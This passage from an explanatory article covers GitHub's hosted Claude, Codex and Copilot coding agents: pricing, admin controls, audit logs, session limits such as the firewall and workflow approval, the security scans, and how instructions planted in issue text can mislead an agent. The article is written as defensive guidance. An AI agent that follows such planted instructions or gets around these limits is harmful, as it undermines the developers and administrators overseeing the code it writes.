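Her chance of getting at least one correct draft is still 93.6%, as with three at once, but she reads about half as many drafts. If the agents tend to fail on the same bugs, she reads slightly more on average. She also has to wait for each new session, and she may never see an idea like Claude's lowercase test if Codex's draft looks good enough. For most small bugs, reading fewer drafts seems worth those drawbacks.

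### Paying Anthropic and OpenAI directly

Developers can also buy model use directly from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose APIs charge by the token. This should cost about the same as Copilot for the same work, because Copilot charges the model makers' published API rates. GitHub (2026), for example, bills Claude Opus 5 at "provider API list price". An individual Copilot plan is cheaper within its monthly allowance, since Pro gives $15 of usage for $10 and Max gives $200 for $100. Business and Enterprise customers get usage worth exactly what they pay. If the developer ran the agents on her own computer, she wouldn't use Actions minutes, but she would have to manage two more accounts and open the pull requests herself.

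The companies' monthly subscriptions are harder to compare because they cap usage instead of charging per token, so their value depends on how close a customer gets to the cap. Someone who runs Claude Code all day may well get more work for her money from Anthropic's subscription than from Copilot credits. But that subscription doesn't cover hosted Claude sessions on GitHub, which use Copilot credits. A developer who wants Claude for one bug and Codex for the next would need two subscriptions and might use only part of each.

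Any price advantage of those subscriptions may also be temporary. *GitHub Copilot's pricing gamble*, from Human Who Codes, argues that GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI all lost money by setting prices low to win users quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic raised its prices shortly before GitHub changed its billing. A team choosing between them should probably avoid paying for a year in advance, and run its usual work through both for a month before deciding.

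## Who controls the agents, and what checks their code?

A company's administrators decide whether its developers can use the hosted Claude and Codex agents. GitHub limits what each session can reach and scans the code it produces. However, GitHub documents most of these limits only for Copilot, and it announced the scans for Claude and Codex four months after launch. Agents running on a developer's own computer are largely outside this system.

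### Who can switch the agents on?

Suppose the online shop belongs to a retail group with a GitHub enterprise account. The shop's programmers have one organization and the warehouse's have another, and each organization owns its repositories. An enterprise administrator has to enable Claude or Codex under "Partner Agents" in the AI Controls settings. An organization administrator then has to enable it in the organization's Copilot settings, so the shop can use Claude while the warehouse leaves it off. The repository's owner also has to allow the agent.

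People who pay for their own Copilot plan turn on Claude or Codex themselves in their settings and choose which repositories the agents can access. According to GitHub, Copilot's own agent is on by default for these users but off by default on company plans.

Turning off Copilot's agent doesn't turn off Claude or Codex, according to GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises*. If the group's security team wants to stop all three hosted agents in an emergency, it has to change three settings. In its governance guide, GitHub recommends keeping third-party agents off until the company has reviewed them.

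### Agents on a developer's own computer

None of those settings affects a local agent in VS Code, which GitHub treats as a feature of the editor. VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes separate controls for companies. A company can install a policy on its computers that disables the Claude agent. It can also use enterprise-managed settings to set central rules on matters such as which commands an agent may run without asking.

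Copilot's harness can enforce these central rules, but the Claude and Codex harnesses can't. VS Code therefore disables both by default at companies that set any such rules, even if the only one is a sandbox setting that the company has turned off. Since version 1.147, administrators have been able to allow either harness anyway, but that harness then runs without the company's rules on permissions, sandboxing, MCP and plugins.

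In October, GitHub (2026) made sandboxing generally available for local Copilot sessions. A sandbox limits the files, networks and credentials that an agent's commands can reach, and companies can require developers to use it. This gives companies that want enforceable rules on developers' computers a good reason to choose Copilot's harness, which can still run Anthropic's models. VS Code's settings presumably don't affect Claude Code in an ordinary terminal, so disabling Claude in the editor may not keep it off a developer's computer.

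### What can administrators see?

Suppose Claude opens a pull request for the postcode bug. The enterprise's audit log records the action and marks it as an agent's, along with the session's ID and who started the session. Separate entries record when a session starts, finishes or fails. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, administrators can filter the log for "actor:Copilot" to see entries from the past 180 days.

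That filter may leave out Claude and Codex, which act through their own apps. Opening the log from the Agents page is safer. According to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026), results from Copilot and third-party agents appear together there.

The AI Controls page also lists recent hosted sessions. Administrators can filter them by agent and organization and, since March, by status, repository and user, according to GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026). They could find every failed Codex session in the shop's repositories, or see which organization uses Claude most. The list goes back 28 days according to GitHub's governance guide, but 24 hours according to GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*, so a company that needs older records should keep its own.

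The audit log doesn't include the agent's reasoning or the commands it ran. Those are in the session log, which administrators have to open one session at a time. In July, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced that enterprises that manage their employees' GitHub accounts can send prompts, responses and tool calls to their own monitoring systems. The announcement covers cloud agents on github.com and Copilot in several editors but doesn't mention Claude or Codex, so a company should check that those agents' sessions appear in the data.

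A drawback of collecting everything is that the records may include source code, or a customer's address that someone pasted into a prompt. For sessions in Copilot's own programs, such as VS Code, companies can instead record who used an agent and on which machine, without the content. GitHub also suggests alerts for events such as agents changing workflow files, attempts to bypass repository rules, and an unusual number of sessions by one user.

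### Limits on a hosted session

GitHub explains the limits on a session in detail for Copilot's agent. It covers Claude and Codex with one general sentence, which gives them the same "security protections, mitigations, and limitations." That should mean that every limit below applies to all three, but GitHub doesn't confirm them one by one. A company can check them with harmless tests:

| Limit | GitHub's rule for Copilot | A test for Claude and Codex |
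|---|---|---|
| Internet access | A firewall allows only listed addresses | Ask the agent to open a harmless page that isn't on the list |
| Branches | The agent can push to one branch, and never directly to main | In a test repository, ask it to commit to main |
| Workflows | They wait for someone with write access to approve them | Look for the "Approve and run workflows" button on a draft |
| Merging | The agent can't approve or merge its pull request | In a test repository, ask it to merge its own draft |

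The firewall most needs testing. By default, it lets Copilot reach GitHub and common sources of software, such as npm. If Copilot tries another address, GitHub blocks the request and adds a warning to the pull request showing the address and the command. But GitHub says the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, the part of the harness that runs commands. Claude and Codex have different harnesses, and GitHub doesn't explain how the firewall handles their tools.

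The firewall also doesn't cover MCP servers or a team's setup steps, and GitHub warns that a sophisticated attack may get around it. Since April, organization administrators have been able to keep it on in every repository and stop individual repositories from adding addresses, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

Copilot can push only to a new branch or, if a developer mentions it on a pull request, to that pull request's branch. It also gets only the passwords and keys the team has set aside for it, not the ones the project's workflows use, according to GitHub's *Application card*.

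Without workflow approval, an agent's code could do through a workflow what the agent can't do directly. In March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators remove this step to get test results sooner (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026), but it warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository. A team whose workflows can publish the live shop should keep the approval step.

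### The scans GitHub added in June

On June 9, GitHub extended three automatic checks to Claude and Codex. Copilot's agent had had them since October 2025. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* describes them:

- **CodeQL** analyzes code for security flaws, such as inserting whatever a customer types as a postcode directly into a database command.
- **Secret scanning** looks for API keys, tokens and other credentials in the code.
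- **Dependency checks** compare newly added libraries with the GitHub Advisory Database, a list of known flaws and malicious packages. They flag malware and any flaw rated High or Critical on CVSS, a standard severity scale.

If a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalizing the pull request. The checks are on by default and don't require GitHub's paid security license. The repository's Copilot settings control these checks for all three agents, even though the settings that turn the agents on are separate. So if an administrator disabled CodeQL because it slowed Copilot down, Claude's and Codex's code won't get that check either.

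Claude and Codex had been available for 125 days by then. GitHub's *Sobre agentes de terceiros*, a Portuguese edition of the documentation page, shows that the sentence about equal protections was already there in February. Yet in June, GitHub wrote that code from third-party agents "now" receives the validation that Copilot's code already had. GitHub didn't explain the difference. Perhaps the February sentence referred only to limits such as the firewall, or perhaps GitHub had tested the scans with some customers before the general release.

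Many customers most likely had no automatic scans of the code Claude and Codex wrote until June, unless they had set up their own. Teams that merged unscanned code from these agents in the spring should consider scanning it now. The gap is also a reason to test the firewall and the other limits, because GitHub's assurance about those comes from the same sentence.

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) listed automatic code review for Copilot, but the June announcement still didn't list it.

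GitHub said the checks had prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. It didn't say how many problems they missed or how often they raised false alarms. By Amplifying's count, Copilot's agent opens thousands of pull requests each weekday, so the checks probably caught problems in a very small share of them over those seven months. The agent may rarely write code with such flaws, or the checks may detect only some of them.

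### What the scans can't find

These tools are good at detecting known kinds of problem, but they don't check whether the code does what the developer wanted. In the earlier example, Copilot's draft deleted the space from stored addresses. That isn't a security flaw, so the draft would pass all three checks and still break the delivery labels.

These checks can also miss security problems. If Codex's gift-card page lets any customer look up the balance on anyone's card, each line may still be ordinary code, and CodeQL can't determine that the shop considers balances private. Secret scanning can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. The dependency check can't recognize a malicious library that nobody has reported, and it doesn't flag flaws rated Medium.

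The agent's fix may also fail or cause another bug. GitHub says Copilot's session log includes details of the analysis and what the agent did in response. If a scan found something, a reviewer should read those details, then check the fix like any other change.

### When text in an issue misleads an agent

A model receives the developer's request and other people's writing as text, and it can't always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. It may therefore follow an instruction in an issue or comment that the developer didn't intend it to follow. The instruction may be malicious, or it may be an old suggestion that the team has since rejected. Public repositories are more exposed because strangers can usually open issues there.

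GitHub's main protection against misleading instructions is that only people with write access can start Copilot's agent. GitHub also keeps the agent from seeing comments by anyone without that access, and removes hidden characters and HTML comments, which people reading the page wouldn't normally see. If a misleading instruction still reaches the agent, the firewall, the branch limit and human review should reduce the damage.

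Visible text can still be a risk. If a stranger reports the postcode bug and the developer assigns that issue to Claude, the agent will presumably read the stranger's description. Before assigning it, she should read the whole issue or write a new one in her own words. Private repositories need some care too, because a colleague may have pasted in text from a customer or a website.

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md need more caution because one bad line can affect many sessions. GitHub recommends a repository rule that requires human review of any change to these files or to MCP settings. Its governance guide calls the built-in protections "not sufficient on their own" and recommends CODEOWNERS, a file that lists who is responsible for particular parts of the code. The shop could use it to require a senior programmer's approval for any change to payments or workflows.

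### What does a second company's agent add?

A company that adds Claude and Codex to Copilot has two more apps that can write to its repositories and two harnesses that GitHub didn't build. Its administrators have more settings to manage and more logs to check. New protections may also reach Claude and Codex later than Copilot, as the June scans did.

Giving one issue to several agents also creates more chances for misleading text to work. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of following a harmful instruction, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the three follows it is:

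1 − 0.98³ = 0.059

The risk rises from 2% to about 6%. The 2% is invented, and the same text may well mislead more than one agent, which would make the increase smaller. Each agent has its own machine and branch, so a misled agent doesn't affect the others' drafts unless someone combines them.

If a company doesn't allow Claude, developers who prefer it may run it on their own computers, where the company sees less of what it does. A hosted session at least leaves an audit record and a pull request that colleagues can inspect.

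A second company's agent may be more useful as a reviewer, since Codex might notice a mistake that another Claude session would repeat. But nobody has measured that benefit in Agent HQ, and the Koopa trial is a reason not to count on it.

The reviewer can also be misled by the issue that misled the author. For the postcode bug, the developer could therefore ask about the code instead of asking whether Claude followed the issue:

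> @codex List every effect this change has on stored addresses, network requests and permissions. Use the code, not the pull request description. Don't change any files.

She can then compare the list with what she wanted. If Codex reports that the change alters stored addresses, she knows where to look before a colleague approves it.
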